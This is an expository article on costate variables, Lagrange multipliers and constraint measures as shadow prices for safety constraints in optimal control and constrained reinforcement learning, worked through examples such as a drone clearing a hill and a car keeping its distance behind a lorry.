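# Costate variables as shadow prices for safety constraints in continuous-time control and reinforcement learning

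## The control problem, Lagrange multipliers and shadow prices

Optimal control is the branch of applied mathematics for steering a system over time to get the best total result. Textbook problems include landing a quadrotor on little fuel and braking a vehicle in minimum time. Reinforcement learning has much the same goal but doesn't start from equations. Instead, a program tries actions, records what follows and adjusts its behaviour. In both fields, a safety requirement often enters the calculation through a Lagrange multiplier, a number that weighs the requirement against performance. This number has an exact meaning as a price in optimal control, but its meaning is less clear in reinforcement learning, where it comes out of a training procedure.

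Suppose a driver following a lorry on a motorway wants to brake and accelerate as little as possible but must stay at least ten metres behind it. The *state* x(t) is what one needs to know at time t to predict what comes next. Here it consists of the gap and the car's speed. The *control* u(t) is what the driver chooses, here the acceleration. The *dynamics*, dx/dt = f(x, u, t), describe how the state changes. The gap changes at the lorry's speed minus the car's, and the car's speed changes at the rate u. The *reward* scores the drive, and a common choice is minus the integral of u², which penalises one hard stop more than a long gentle one.

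The ten-metre requirement is a *state constraint*, which requires h(x, t) ≤ 0 at every moment. Here h is ten metres minus the gap, so h > 0 means unsafe. The constraint is also *hard*, meaning that it must hold throughout every drive, not just on average. An engineer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the car gets close, but Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that a penalty near an obstacle discourages collision without guaranteeing avoidance.

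A solution can be a plan, which lists the control for each moment from one starting state and is of little use once the lorry departs from its predicted path. A *policy* (control engineers call it a feedback law) assigns a control to every state, so it still applies after a disturbance. The *value function* V(x, t) is the best total reward obtainable from state x at time t, and the best policy achieves it.

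### A static problem with numbers

Multipliers are easier to see with time taken out. One of Lee's examples, with the sign turned so that it maximises reward, is to choose a number x that makes −(x − 2)² as large as possible while x ≤ 1. Without the limit the answer is x = 2, with reward 0. With it the answer is x = 1, with reward −1. Write the limit as g(x) = x − 1 ≤ 0 and subtract it from the reward with a weight λ ≥ 0:

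L(x, λ) = −(x − 2)² − λ(x − 1)

This expression is the Lagrangian L, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. *Stationarity* requires the slope of L in x to be zero at the solution, so −2(x − 2) − λ = 0. At x = 1, this gives λ = 2. A charge of 2 per unit of x is just enough to make x = 1 the best choice when x is unconstrained.

*Complementary slackness* requires λ·g(x) = 0, so either the solution is on the limit or the multiplier λ is zero. If the limit were x ≤ 3, the unrestricted choice x = 2 would be allowed and λ would be 0. The multiplier can also be zero when the solution is on the limit, as happens with x ≤ 2, because the unrestricted choice already satisfies that limit. Stationarity and complementary slackness, together with g(x) ≤ 0 and λ ≥ 0, make up the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

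If we loosen the limit to x ≤ 1 + ε, the best reward becomes F(ε) = −(1 − ε)². Its slope at ε = 0 is 2, which equals λ. This match is general. As ε changes, the solution x* moves, so the reward f changes at the rate f′(x*)·dx*/dε. Stationarity gives f′(x*) = λg′(x*), and since the solution stays on the limit as the limit moves, g′(x*)·dx*/dε = 1. Therefore, dF/dε = λ.

That derivative is the *shadow price*, the rate at which the best achievable reward changes as a constraint loosens slightly. In Lee's illustration, the objective is in dollars and the limit is in kilowatts, so the shadow price is in dollars per kilowatt. For the car, it would be in reward per metre of gap.

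The shadow price is accurate only for small changes in the limit. Loosening the limit by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.0199, close to the predicted 0.02, but loosening it by 0.5 raises the reward by 0.75 when the price predicts 1. Tightening it by 0.5 lowers the reward by 1.25, when the price again predicts 1. In both directions, the price predicts more reward than is achieved. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that wherever strong duality holds (discussed below), F(ε) ≤ F(0) + λε for changes of any size. The price can therefore understate how much reward is lost under a stricter safety limit. Lee adds that the price predicts the reward after someone has solved the problem again under the new limit, so a trained policy gains nothing from a looser limit unless someone retrains it.

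With two decisions, the form of the limit matters. Suppose the reward is −½(x₁ − 2)² − ½(x₂ − 1)², so the unconstrained optimum is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Under a shared limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, Lee's version, each decision falls by ½. The solution is 1.5 and 0.5, the single multiplier is ½, and the reward is −0.25. If each decision instead has its own limit, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, the total allowance is still 2, but the solution is 1 and 1, the multipliers are 1 and 0, and the reward falls to −0.5. If x₁ and x₂ stand for the risk taken at two moments, the shared limit is a budget and the separate limits are a hard constraint. The budget gives a higher reward because it allows the risk at the first moment to exceed the separate limit by 50%. The budget's multiplier of ½ is not enough to recover the hard constraint's prices of 1 and 0.

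### When there is no price

All this assumes that a finite multiplier exists. The usual guarantee is *Slater's condition*, which requires some option x that satisfies the constraint strictly, g(x) < 0. In the first example, x = 0 satisfies this condition.

For any λ ≥ 0, maximising L over all x, allowed or not, gives a value at least as high as the best allowed reward, because the term −λg(x) is never negative when x is allowed. Every multiplier therefore gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one. For convex problems (a concave reward and convex constraints), Slater's condition ensures that the lowest bound equals the best allowed reward, which is called strong duality, and that some finite λ attains it. *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions* (Iancu, 2025) proves this geometrically. When every option is plotted by its constraint value and its objective, the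 multiplier appears as the slope of a line that touches the plotted set at the optimum. An option that satisfies the constraint with room to spare rules out a vertical line, which would correspond to an infinite shadow price.

Without such an option, even a convex problem can have a gap between the best reward and the bound that multipliers give. Iancu's example, again turned into a maximisation, has the reward −e^(−x) and the constraint x²/y ≤ 0 with y ≥ 1. Only x = 0 is allowed, so the best reward is −1. But for any multiplier λ, a large x with a much larger y makes the penalty negligible and brings the reward arbitrarily close to 0. Every multiplier therefore gives the bound 0, which is 1 above the best reward. Loosening the constraint by any amount lifts the attainable reward from −1 to arbitrarily close to 0, so the best reward has no finite rate of change as the constraint is loosened.

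*Lecture notes convex nonlinear optimization* gives an example of a milder failure, which is to minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0. The bounds approach the right answer, but only as λ goes to infinity. Loosening the constraint to x² ≤ 0.01 lowers the minimum by 0.1, or 10 per unit of loosening. Loosening it to x² ≤ 0.0001 lowers the minimum by 0.01, or 100 per unit.

An engineer can produce this case by accident. Suppose the earlier limit x ≤ 1 is rewritten as "the squared overshoot beyond 1 must be at most zero". The allowed choices are the same, but the multiplier of 2 no longer exists. Penalizing the squared overshoot with a weight of 9 gives x = 1.1, a weight of 99 gives x = 1.01, and no finite weight gives x = 1. If the engineer penalizes the overshoot without squaring it, every weight of 2 or more gives x = 1, so a procedure that settles on a weight of 7 enforces the limit but doesn't find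 the shadow price, which is 2.

If some option satisfies the constraint with margin G, the multiplier is at most the reward lost by moving from the constrained optimum to that option, divided by G. In the first example, x = 0 has a margin of 1 and a reward of −4, compared with −1 at the constrained optimum, so λ is at most 3 (its actual value is 2). *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) uses a bound of this type, L_f·R/G, where L_f caps the steepness of the objective and R measures the size of the set of choices. Halving the margin doubles this bound. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), analyses of constrained reinforcement learning routinely assume a policy with a positive safety margin to get strong duality and a finite bound on the multiplier.

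Slater's condition does not guarantee a unique shadow price. Lee minimises x₁ subject to −x₁ ≤ 0 and −2x₁ ≤ 0, which is the same limit written twice. Many points satisfy both constraints strictly, so Slater's condition holds, yet any nonnegative pair with λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 1 satisfies the KKT conditions. Loosening only one constraint leaves the minimum unchanged because the other still binds, while tightening only one raises it. Robots with overlapping safety rules can run into the same ambiguity.

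### Learning a policy from data

Reinforcement learning usually works in discrete time, on a Markov decision process. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on the current state and action. An action is what control theory calls a control. The program maximises the expected *return*, the sum of rewards, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The policy is typically a neural network that maps a state to a distribution over actions, which leaves some randomness for exploration.

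Many training methods use two networks. *From Ticks to Flows* (2026) describes the *actor* as the part that makes decisions and the *critic* as an estimate of the value function that guides the actor's improvement. In each round of training, the current policy runs for a while, the critic fits the resulting returns, and the actor shifts towards actions that did better than the critic had estimated. This needs no model of the dynamics, which is much of the appeal. But the critic estimates the return of the *current* policy, which is the best obtainable return only if that policy is already optimal. Lee also states that this kind of training does not by itself make every action or trajectory safe.

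In continuous time, the return is an integral and the state follows a differential equation, often with random noise, but the data still arrive at discrete moments. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (Hernandez, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty in this setting that does not arise at a fixed time step. Discrete-time methods often learn a Q-function, the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. As the duration of the action shrinks to zero, the Q-function stops depending on the action, because braking for a hundredth of a second hardly changes the drive. Hernandez and colleagues therefore use an advantage *rate*, the gain per unit of time from holding an action briefly before returning to the policy.

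To add a safety constraint, practitioners often define a cost, such as the number of seconds the car spends closer than ten metres, and cap its expected total at a budget d. This makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A multiplier λ weighs expected cost against expected return, and training adjusts λ along with the policy.

During training, this λ need not be a shadow price. For a fixed policy with mean cost c, the multiplier's objective is λ(d − c), and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its exact minimiser jumps from zero to the largest permitted value as c crosses d. The same happens in the static problem, where the best multiplier is 0 when x is fixed at 0.9 and the largest permitted value when x is fixed at 1.1. The multiplier takes the value 2 only when x is also the best response to λ.

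### Three multipliers

So there are three quantities that people call a multiplier, or a shadow price, in work on safe control.

| Multiplier | What it prices | Form | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costate, p(t) | A displacement of the state at time t | One number per state variable, at every time | Either |
| Constraint measure, μ | The safety limit at each moment | Weight distributed over time | Never negative |
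| Scalar multiplier, λ | The budget d for expected safety cost | One number for the whole task | Never negative |

The costate comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle, the central theorem of optimal control, which treats the dynamics as an equation that the solution must satisfy at every moment. The costate is the multiplier on that equation, so it can have either sign. When the lorry brakes, an extra metre of gap has positive value to the car behind, while an extra metre per second of speed has negative value. A costate exists even without a safety limit, as when a car on an empty road has to reach a certain place by a certain time. Lee's example of a large costate is the one for a robot's sideways position near a narrow passage, where a small error greatly changes what the robot can still achieve. This costate measures the value of a small change in the robot's position, but it does not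 show how much a wider passage would be worth.

The constraint measure gives the shadow price of the safety constraint. For a car that must keep a gap of at least ten metres, it gives how much reward the driver would gain if the required gap were slightly smaller for a short stretch around time t. By complementary slackness, the measure is zero over any stretch where the gap is larger than ten metres.

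The scalar multiplier λ is instead the shadow price of a budget on the average time spent too close. Its units are reward per second, whereas the price of the safety limit is in reward per metre. With a budget of two seconds per trip, a car that keeps its distance on nine trips and spends twenty seconds too close on the tenth meets the budget. Averaging over training can hide larger violations. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) cites a result that the net violation, in which good episodes offset bad ones, can be zero while the sum of the bad ones alone grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Setting the budget to zero would roughly restore the hard constraint, but Slater's condition then fails because no policy can spend less than zero seconds too close, and the multiplier may be infinite or settle anywhere above some threshold.

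Control theory and reinforcement learning share much of their mathematics, and in favourable cases a multiplier learned from data equals a costate or a constraint measure. But a learning system samples its environment at intervals, approximates its multipliers with networks, and often trains on a simulator whose dynamics are wrong. Each of these can move the learned multiplier away from the shadow price, though it may still be large enough to keep the car ten metres back.

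## How the maximum principle prices a state constraint

The costate and the constraint measure come from the same theorem, and a small problem with a known answer shows how they fit together. A drone flies over a hill at a steady forward speed. Its height x starts at 0, it can climb at any rate u from 0 to 3, and it can't descend. The ground below it at time t has height 1 − (t − 2)², which is negative until t = 1 and peaks at 1 when t = 2. The flight ends at t = 3. The drone must never be lower than the ground, and it should climb as little as possible:

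maximise −∫u dt on [0, 3], where dx/dt = u, x(0) = 0, 0 ≤ u ≤ 3 and h(x, t) = 1 − (t − 2)² − x ≤ 0

In *The Maximum Principle*, Sethi (2021) uses this problem (without the drone) to show why a costate may have to jump. The optimal flight can be found without any theory. The drone stays at 0 until t = 1, follows the ground up at the rate u = 2(2 − t) until t = 2, and stays at 1 after that. Its reward is −1, and no safe flight can do better because each must be at height 1 or more when it passes the summit.

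### The costate without a limit

Take a general problem first, with a running reward r, a final reward φ and no safety limit:

J = φ(x(T)) + ∫r(x, u, t) dt, where dx/dt = f(x, u, t)

A change of control at one moment shifts the state at every later moment, which makes its effect on J awkward to compute. The costate gets round this. On any real trajectory f − dx/dt is zero, so adding p(t)·(f − dx/dt) to the integrand leaves J unchanged, whatever the function p. Write H = r + p·f, which is the *Hamiltonian*, and integrate the term in dx/dt by parts:

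J = φ(x(T)) − p(T)·x(T) + p(0)·x(0) + ∫(H + x·dp/dt) dt

If the trajectory shifts by a small amount δx, J changes by ∫(H_x + dp/dt)·δx dt plus (φ_x − p(T))·δx(T), where subscripts denote derivatives. We are free to choose p, so we choose it to make both terms vanish:

dp/dt = −H_x and p(T) = φ_x(x(T))

The indirect effects through the state now cancel, so a small change δu in the control changes J by ∫H_u·δu dt. The costate equation runs backwards from the end of the task. An extra unit of state at time t is worth the reward it earns over the next instant plus the value of whatever it has become by then, which is why people read p as the slope of the value function.

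*Maximum Principles* (Chachuat, 2009) lists these equations together with H_u = 0 for smooth problems. Pontryagin's principle instead requires u to maximise H over the allowed controls, so it also covers controls with bounds. We need this version for the drone because its Hamiltonian, H = −u + pu = (p − 1)u, is linear in u. The best control is therefore 0 when p < 1 and 3 when p > 1.

### Adding the limit

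To include the requirement h ≤ 0, subtract ∫h dμ from J, much as the static problem subtracted λg(x). The measure μ gives a weight to each stretch of time. It may have a density m(t), in which case dμ = m(t) dt, and it may also have atoms. A shift δx now changes J by a further −∫h_x·δx dμ, and the costate has to absorb that too. An optimal path then satisfies the following conditions:

- Costate equation: dp = −H_x dt + h_x dμ.
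- Terminal condition: p = φ_x(x(T)) at the end, after any atom at T.
- Maximisation: at almost every t, u(t) maximises H(x(t), u, p(t), t) over the allowed controls.
- Sign and slackness: μ ≥ 0, with weight only at times when h(x(t), t) = 0.

Integrating the costate equation across an atom at time τ gives the jump

p(τ−) = p(τ+) − μ({τ})h_x

where p(τ−) and p(τ+) are the costate just before and just after τ.

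Bourdin (2016), in *Note on Pontryagin maximum principle with running state constraints and smooth dynamics*, gives a full proof of the theorem, using the sign conventions for minimisation. The proof defines a penalty that combines two quantities: how far a control falls short of a target slightly better than the optimum, and how far it violates the state constraint. It then changes nearly optimal controls on small sets of times. Dividing each quantity by the penalty and taking limits gives the multipliers.

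For the drone, neither the reward nor the dynamics contains x, so H_x = 0. With h_x = −1, the costate equation becomes dp = −dμ, so p can only fall, and it falls exactly where μ assigns weight to the limit. There is no final reward, so p ends at 0.

We can now work backwards. After t = 2 the drone is above the ground, so μ has no weight there and p = 0. Between t = 1 and t = 2 the optimal control lies strictly between its bounds. The Hamiltonian is linear in the control, so it can have a maximum there only if its slope is zero, which means p = 1. Because p is constant, μ has no weight between t = 1 and t = 2, even though the drone is at the limit the whole time. At t = 2 the costate falls from 1 to 0, so μ has an atom of weight 1 there. Before t = 1 the drone is above the ground and p is constant. An atom at t = 1 would make that constant larger than 1, and the drone would have to climb at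 full rate from the start. The drone doesn't climb at full rate, so there is no atom at t = 1.

The measure is therefore a single atom of weight 1 at the summit. Sethi's solution in *The Maximum Principle* has the same numbers. By a theorem in that chapter, the conditions are also sufficient for optimality here, because the maximised Hamiltonian is concave in x and the constraints are linear. If the flight ended at t = 2, the atom would be at the final time and p would still be 1 just before it.

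### Checking the price

If the ground rises by ε everywhere, the drone must reach 1 + ε, so the reward falls by ε. This equals ε times the total weight, which is 1.

Now suppose the ground rises by 0.1 only between t = 1.4 and t = 1.6. The drone has to be at 0.74 by t = 1.4 and at 0.94 by t = 1.6. It then stays at 0.94 until the original hillside reaches that height at about t = 1.76, and follows the ground to the summit. It has climbed earlier but no further, so the reward is still −1, as it is for any rise up to 0.16 in this window. A larger rise makes the raised ground taller than the summit, and a rise of 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.04. The first-order effect on the reward at t = 1.5 is zero, which agrees with the measure. Digging out the hillside doesn't increase the reward either. A drone can therefore spend a long stretch at the safety limit where small changes to the limit don't affect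 the reward.

This is because the best reward is minus the height of the highest ground, which a small change in the ground affects only near the summit. The example also shows why the multiplier can't be an ordinary function. The multiplier's weight totals 1, and all of it must lie within every interval centered on t = 2, however short. The area under an ordinary function over such an interval shrinks to zero as the interval does.

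In general, Bourdin's proof treats the constraint value h(x(t), t) as a point in the space of continuous functions of time. A multiplier must assign a number linearly to every small continuous change of the limit, and every well-behaved rule of that kind is an integral against a measure. Continuity matters for the price because a spire of zero width on the summit adds its full height to the drone's cost, whereas a pit of zero width doesn't lower the cost at all, since the ground beside it is still 1 high. Even a pit 0.05 deep between t = 1.9 and t = 2.1 lowers the cost by only 0.01, because the ground at its edges has height 0.99.

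Bourdin's proof requires the set of safe functions to have an interior, for much the same reason that Slater's condition requires an option that satisfies the constraints with margin to spare. Comparing functions by their average squared difference would make the multipliers ordinary functions, but the safe set would then have no interior. A brief spike can make a function unsafe while barely changing that average, so even a function that is safe by a wide margin has unsafe functions arbitrarily close to it.

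Discounting, which is routine in reinforcement learning, moves some of the shadow price from the summit to the hillside. *The Maximum Principle* also solves a version with reward −∫e^(−0.1t)u dt. The drone's best flight is the same, but the costate is now e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 until t = 1, then e^(−0.1t) until t = 2, and then 0. Since the costate falls gradually along the hillside, μ has a density there, with a total weight of 0.086, and the atom at the summit shrinks to 0.819. Raising the hillside now lowers the best achievable reward because the drone must climb earlier, when its effort is discounted less.

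### A correct price that does not select the action

Without discounting, p = 1 until t = 2, so H = (p − 1)u is zero for every u, and any climb rate maximises it. On the hillside, the rate u = 2(2 − t) follows from the requirement to stay exactly on the ground, dh/dt = 0, rather than from the price.

The drone could also earn the same reward of −1 by climbing at rate 3 until t = 1/3 and then holding its height at 1. This flight touches the ground only at the summit, and it has the same costate and the same atom. But a controller given the exact p(t) and allowed to use any maximiser of H could choose u = 0 and fly into the hill just after t = 1, or choose u = 3 until t = 2 and reach a height of 6. A small error in p makes one of these choices the only maximiser, u = 0 at p = 0.99 and u = 3 at p = 1.01.

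### Where along the path the price falls

When a path follows its limit for a while, it reaches the limit at the *entry time* and leaves it at the *exit time*. If the path only touches the limit, it does so at a *contact time*. Control theorists call all three *junction times*. The drone that follows the ground has its entry time at t = 1 and its exit time at t = 2, while the drone that climbs early has a single contact time at t = 2.

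If a costate jumps, it usually does so at a junction. *The Maximum Principle* gives conditions that rule out a jump, such as the path meeting or leaving the limit at an angle. At t = 1 the drone flies level into ground that is rising at rate 2, so the costate must be continuous there. At t = 2 it leaves along the tangent, with u at its lower bound of 0, and a jump is possible. The Hamiltonian condition H(τ−) = H(τ+) + μ({τ})h_t provides a second check. At t = 1, H is zero on both sides and h_t = 2, so μ({1}) = 0.

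The *order* of the constraint, which is the number of times one must differentiate h in time before the control appears, also matters. For the drone, dh/dt = 2(2 − t) − u, so the order is one. For the car behind the lorry, the driver's acceleration appears only in the second derivative, so the order is two. The drone can avoid the ground at the last moment by starting to climb, as long as the ground isn't rising faster than 3, but a car that reaches the ten-metre line while still closing on the lorry will cross it however hard the driver brakes.

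Frankowska, in *Regularity of the Adjoint Variable in Optimal Control under State Constraints*, proves that the costate has no jumps between the start and the end if, roughly, the control acts directly on the constrained quantity and the reward is strictly curved in the control. The drone's reward is linear in u, so the result doesn't apply to it. If the reward is −½∫u² dt instead, maximising the Hamiltonian gives u = p. The drone climbs in a straight line at rate 0.536, meets the hillside at a tangent at t = √3 ≈ 1.73, and follows the ground to the summit. The costate declines smoothly from 0.536 to 0 on that last stretch. The measure has no atoms, and its density of 2 from t = 1.73 to t = 2 gives a total weight of 0.536. Raising the ground everywhere by a small ε reduces the reward by 0.536ε, so the measure again gives the correct shadow price.

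The shadow price can also be spread over time when the reward depends on the state along the way. In another of Sethi's examples, the reward is −∫x dt on [0, 2], with x(0) = 1, x ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. The state falls to 0 at t = 1 and stays there, and μ has density 1 from then on. Lowering the bound on x by ε over any short interval after t = 1 raises the reward by about ε times the interval's length.

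With a second-order constraint, the control doesn't act directly on the constrained quantity, so atoms can appear even when the reward is strictly curved. In the Bryson–Denham problem, a standard test case, a point mass starts at position 0 with velocity 1 and must return to 0 with velocity −1 at t = 1. Its position must not exceed a ceiling ℓ. The reward is −½∫u² dt, where u is the acceleration. For a low ceiling, the mass reaches ℓ at t = 3ℓ, rests there and leaves at t = 1 − 3ℓ. According to *State-constrained optimal control with the theory of functional connections* (Trélat and Mortari, 2026), the measure has an atom of weight 2/(9ℓ²) at each of these two times and is zero everywhere else.

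With ℓ = 1/9, the two atoms are at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3, and each has weight 18. The costate for position is −18 before the first atom, 0 while the mass rests against the ceiling, and +18 after the second. The best reward is −4/(9ℓ) = −4, and its derivative with respect to ℓ is 4/(9ℓ²) = 36, the sum of the atoms. The car problem has the same structure if the reward is minus the integral of u² and the lorry keeps a steady speed. The shadow price of the ten-metre rule is then probably also concentrated at the moments when the car settles at ten metres and when it drops back. In a variant with an added known force, Trélat and Mortari find a density along the ceiling as well as the atoms.

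For linear systems with a quadratic control cost, Trélat and Mortari also derive an exact formula for the price of caution. The reward that any safe path loses compared with the best one is

∫(distance kept from the limit) dμ + ½∫(difference between the two controls)² dt

Staying 0.01 below the ceiling at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3 therefore worsens the objective by at least 0.36, whatever the mass does at other times. Lowering the whole ceiling by 0.01 worsens the optimal value by 0.396, of which the second term contributes 0.036.

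### Adjoining the derivative instead

So far we have attached the multiplier to h itself, which is the *direct* way of adjoining the constraint. The *indirect* way attaches a multiplier ν(t) to dh/dt and requires dh/dt ≤ 0 whenever h = 0. The control appears in dh/dt for a first-order constraint, so ν can be an ordinary function. *A Survey of the Maximum Principles for Optimal Control Problems with State Constraints* (Hartl, Sethi and Vickson, 1995) describes both, and Sethi's chapter takes its conversion formulas from it.

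In the drone problem, the indirect multiplier ν is 1 from t = 1 to t = 2 and 0 otherwise. The indirect costate falls from 1 to 0 at the entry time, whereas the direct one falls at the exit. We can recover μ from ν and the indirect costate. The density of μ is the rate at which ν declines, which is zero here. Its atom at exit is the value of ν just before exit, which is 1. Its atom at entry is the size of the indirect costate's jump minus the value of ν just after entry, which is 1 − 1 = 0. Thus ν(t) is the total weight of μ from t to the exit, including the atom at exit. Making the ground rise slightly more at time t lifts all the later ground up to the exit, so ν(t) has to include the shadow prices for that whole stretch.

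In *Sensitivity Relations for Optimal Control Problems with State Constraints*, Bettiol and Vinter call p the true costate and define another version, a continuous pseudo-costate, by subtracting the accumulated jumps, q(t) = p(t) − ∫h_x dμ, where the integral runs from the start up to t. Many textbooks use q because it satisfies a simpler equation. For the drone, the versions compare as follows.

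| Time | True costate | Pseudo-costate | Indirect costate | Indirect multiplier ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An extra unit of height saves one unit of climbing if it comes before the summit and nothing if it comes after. Only the true costate matches these values throughout. Anyone who reads a solver's costate as a price needs to know which version the solver uses.

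The textbook conditions assume that μ consists of a density and finitely many atoms. Hartl, Sethi and Vickson called their versions "informal theorems" because they lacked complete proofs. *The Maximum Principle* repeats this warning and adds that a problem very rarely needs more complicated multipliers. Bourdin gives a complete proof of the version with a general measure.

### When the reward drops out

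Bourdin's theorem also includes a multiplier ψ ≥ 0 on the reward, and it guarantees only that ψ and μ are not both zero. If ψ is positive, we can rescale so that ψ = 1, as the conditions above do. If ψ is zero, the reward disappears from the conditions, so μ is not a price.

This can happen when a path starts on its limit. Suppose the drone's flight begins at t = 1, at ground level. If we set ψ = 0, put an atom at the starting instant and let p = 0 afterwards, then H is zero for every control, and every safe flight satisfies the conditions, including wasteful ones. The correct multipliers, with ψ = 1 and the atom at the summit, still exist, but nothing in the conditions makes a solver choose them. *A Survey on Regularity Conditions for State-Constrained Optimal Control Problems* (2020) reviews the assumptions that exclude such cases.

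Bettiol and Vinter assume that near the limit some control always reduces h at or above a minimum speed, and prove that multipliers with ψ = 1 then exist. The drone meets this condition on the hillside, where the ground rises at a rate of at most 2 and the drone can climb at 3. Slater's condition can also be used to prove this, but it fails in a spacecraft rendezvous that Trélat and Mortari study, because the target lies on the edge of the permitted approach corridor. They instead take the measure from a numerical solution and check directly that it satisfies the multiplier rule. For limits on a total, such as an energy budget, *Multiplier Sensitivity in Isoperimetric Optimal Control* (2026) separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that the best reward has a certain slope, which is a fact about the value function. The second is that this slope equals Pontryagin's multiplier,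 which takes a further argument that requires ψ > 0.

### A barrier that turns into the measure

Computing a measure is harder than computing a function, particularly when nobody knows in advance where the junctions are. Malisani (2023), in *Interior point methods in optimal control problems of affine systems*, replaces the limit with an extra reward ε·log(−h), which falls to minus infinity as the path approaches the limit. The new problem has no state constraint, so its costate is continuous. If H still denotes the Hamiltonian without the barrier, then

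dp/dt = −H_x + (−ε/h)h_x

This is the earlier costate equation with μ replaced by the density −ε/h. The density is positive because h is negative, and it is large where the path is close to the limit.

Malisani proves that the optimal paths of the new problem stay strictly inside the limit and that the area under −ε/h stays bounded as ε shrinks. Therefore, along some sequence of ε tending to zero, the path, the costate and the densities converge to a path, a costate and a measure μ that satisfy the original conditions. The densities converge in the sense that their integral against any continuous function of time approaches that function's integral against μ, but their values at a given instant may not converge. The proof covers nonlinear systems in which the control enters linearly.

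The drone shows this in numbers, with the bounds on u left as they are. Because −ε/h is positive at all times, p falls steadily and equals 1 at only one instant. The drone must therefore climb at rate 3 until that instant and then hold its height, at some 1 + δ. While it does so, the density is ε/(δ + (t − 2)²), a bell-shaped curve centred on the summit. The area under this curve from the switch to the end must be 1, because p falls from 1 to 0 over that period. For small ε the area is close to πε/√δ, so δ ≈ π²ε². Solving the condition numerically gives these values:

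| ε | Height held | Density at t = 2 | Weight within 0.1 of t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.074 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 1.001 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 1.00001 | 102 | 0.98 |

The density at the summit grows without bound, and only its integral around that point converges, to the atom's weight of 1. An engineer who reads the multiplier at t = 2 would get a shadow price that depends almost entirely on ε. Time-sampled multipliers need similar care.

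The flight converges to the one that climbs at full rate until t = 1/3 and then stays at height 1. This limiting flight never follows the hillside, but it earns the same reward as the flight that does and has the same atom at the summit.

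## The costate as the gradient of the value function

A costate belongs to one path, whereas the value function V(x, t) covers every state. Where V is smooth, the costate is its slope along the optimal path. To see why, suppose the system is at x at time t and applies a control u for a short time dt. It earns r dt and arrives at x + f dt, from where the best obtainable reward is V(x + f dt, t + dt). So V(x, t) is the maximum over u of r dt + V(x + f dt, t + dt). Expanding the last term to first order and dividing by dt gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation*:

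−V_t = max over u of [r(x, u, t) + V_x·f(x, u, t)], with V(x, T) = φ(x)

The bracket is the Hamiltonian with V_x in place of p. Now take an optimal path x*(t) with its control u*(t), and define p(t) = V_x(x*(t), t). Consider the quantity

V_t(x, t) + r(x, u*(t), t) + V_x(x, t)·f(x, u*(t), t)

With the control fixed at u*(t), V_t + H is zero at x = x*(t). At any other x it is zero or negative, because u*(t) may not be the best control there. It therefore has a maximum at x*(t), so its derivative in x is zero there: V_xt + V_xx·f + H_x = 0. The first two terms are the rate at which p = V_x changes along the path, so dp/dt = −H_x, which is the costate equation. The terminal condition V(x, T) = φ(x) gives p(T) = φ_x.

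For a numerical check, let dx/dt = u on [0, 1] with x(0) = 2 and reward −½∫u² dt − ½x(1)². The value function is V = −½x²/(2 − t), so at the start the best reward is −1 and its slope with respect to x is also −1. Starting at 2.1 instead lowers the best reward by 0.1025, close to the 0.1 predicted from the slope.

The derivation needs second derivatives of V. In *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022), Caillau, Ferretti and colleagues state the result for a twice continuously differentiable V and call such assumptions "unrealistically strong".

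### The slope of a critic

The critic in reinforcement learning is a network that estimates V. Since p = V_x, differentiating the critic with respect to the state can estimate the costate from data, without a model of the dynamics. The same identity relates the Hamiltonian to the advantage rate that Hernandez and colleagues use, which is the gain per unit of time from holding an action briefly. In the notation above, that rate is V_t + r + V_x·f, or the Hamiltonian plus V_t. A program that learns advantage rates therefore learns the Hamiltonian up to the V_t term, even if it never computes a costate.

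The critic's slope is the costate only if the critic's policy is optimal. In the example, the return under a policy that always applies u = 0 is −½x². The slope of this return at x = 2 is −2, twice the true costate, because the policy does nothing to reduce the distance. In general, the slope of the return under a policy π(x, t) satisfies dp/dt = −H_x − H_u·π_x along the policy's path. The term H_u·π_x is zero when π maximises the Hamiltonian strictly between the control's bounds, because H_u = 0 there.

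A critic usually discounts future reward to the current time t rather than to time 0, so the costate is e^(−ρt)V_x, where ρ is the discount rate. Even if a critic's values are accurate, its gradient may not be. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to V changes V by at most 0.001 but changes its gradient by up to 1.

### What survives under a state constraint

State constraints tend to put kinks in V. Before the summit, provided the drone can still clear the hill, V = −(1 − x) below height 1 and V = 0 above it. After the summit, V = 0 at every height. Along the flight that follows the ground, the slope of V is 1 until t = 2 and 0 afterwards, which matches the costate and its jump. The drone that climbs early waits at height 1, on the kink. Its costate is also 1, which is the rate at which V falls if the drone loses height, while V stays the same if it gains height.

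When V has no ordinary slope, *sensitivity relations* connect the costate to V through a *generalized gradient*. This gradient consists of the limits of V's slopes as states strictly inside the safe set approach x*(t), together with every value between those limits. At the drone's kink, it is the interval from 0 to 1.

Bettiol and Vinter prove such a relation for problems with a fixed start and a final reward. (Adding a state that accumulates the running reward turns it into a final one.) Their hypotheses are:

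- The dynamics grow at most linearly in x, and a small change in x changes f at most proportionally.
- The final reward changes at most proportionally with x, at least locally, and so do the first derivatives of h.
- Near the limit, some control always makes h fall at a rate of at least γ > 0. This is the *inward-pointing condition*.

Then there is *some* costate p, with a measure μ, that satisfies the maximum principle with ψ = 1 and for which

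(−H(t), p(t)) lies in the generalized gradient of V in (t, x), for almost every t

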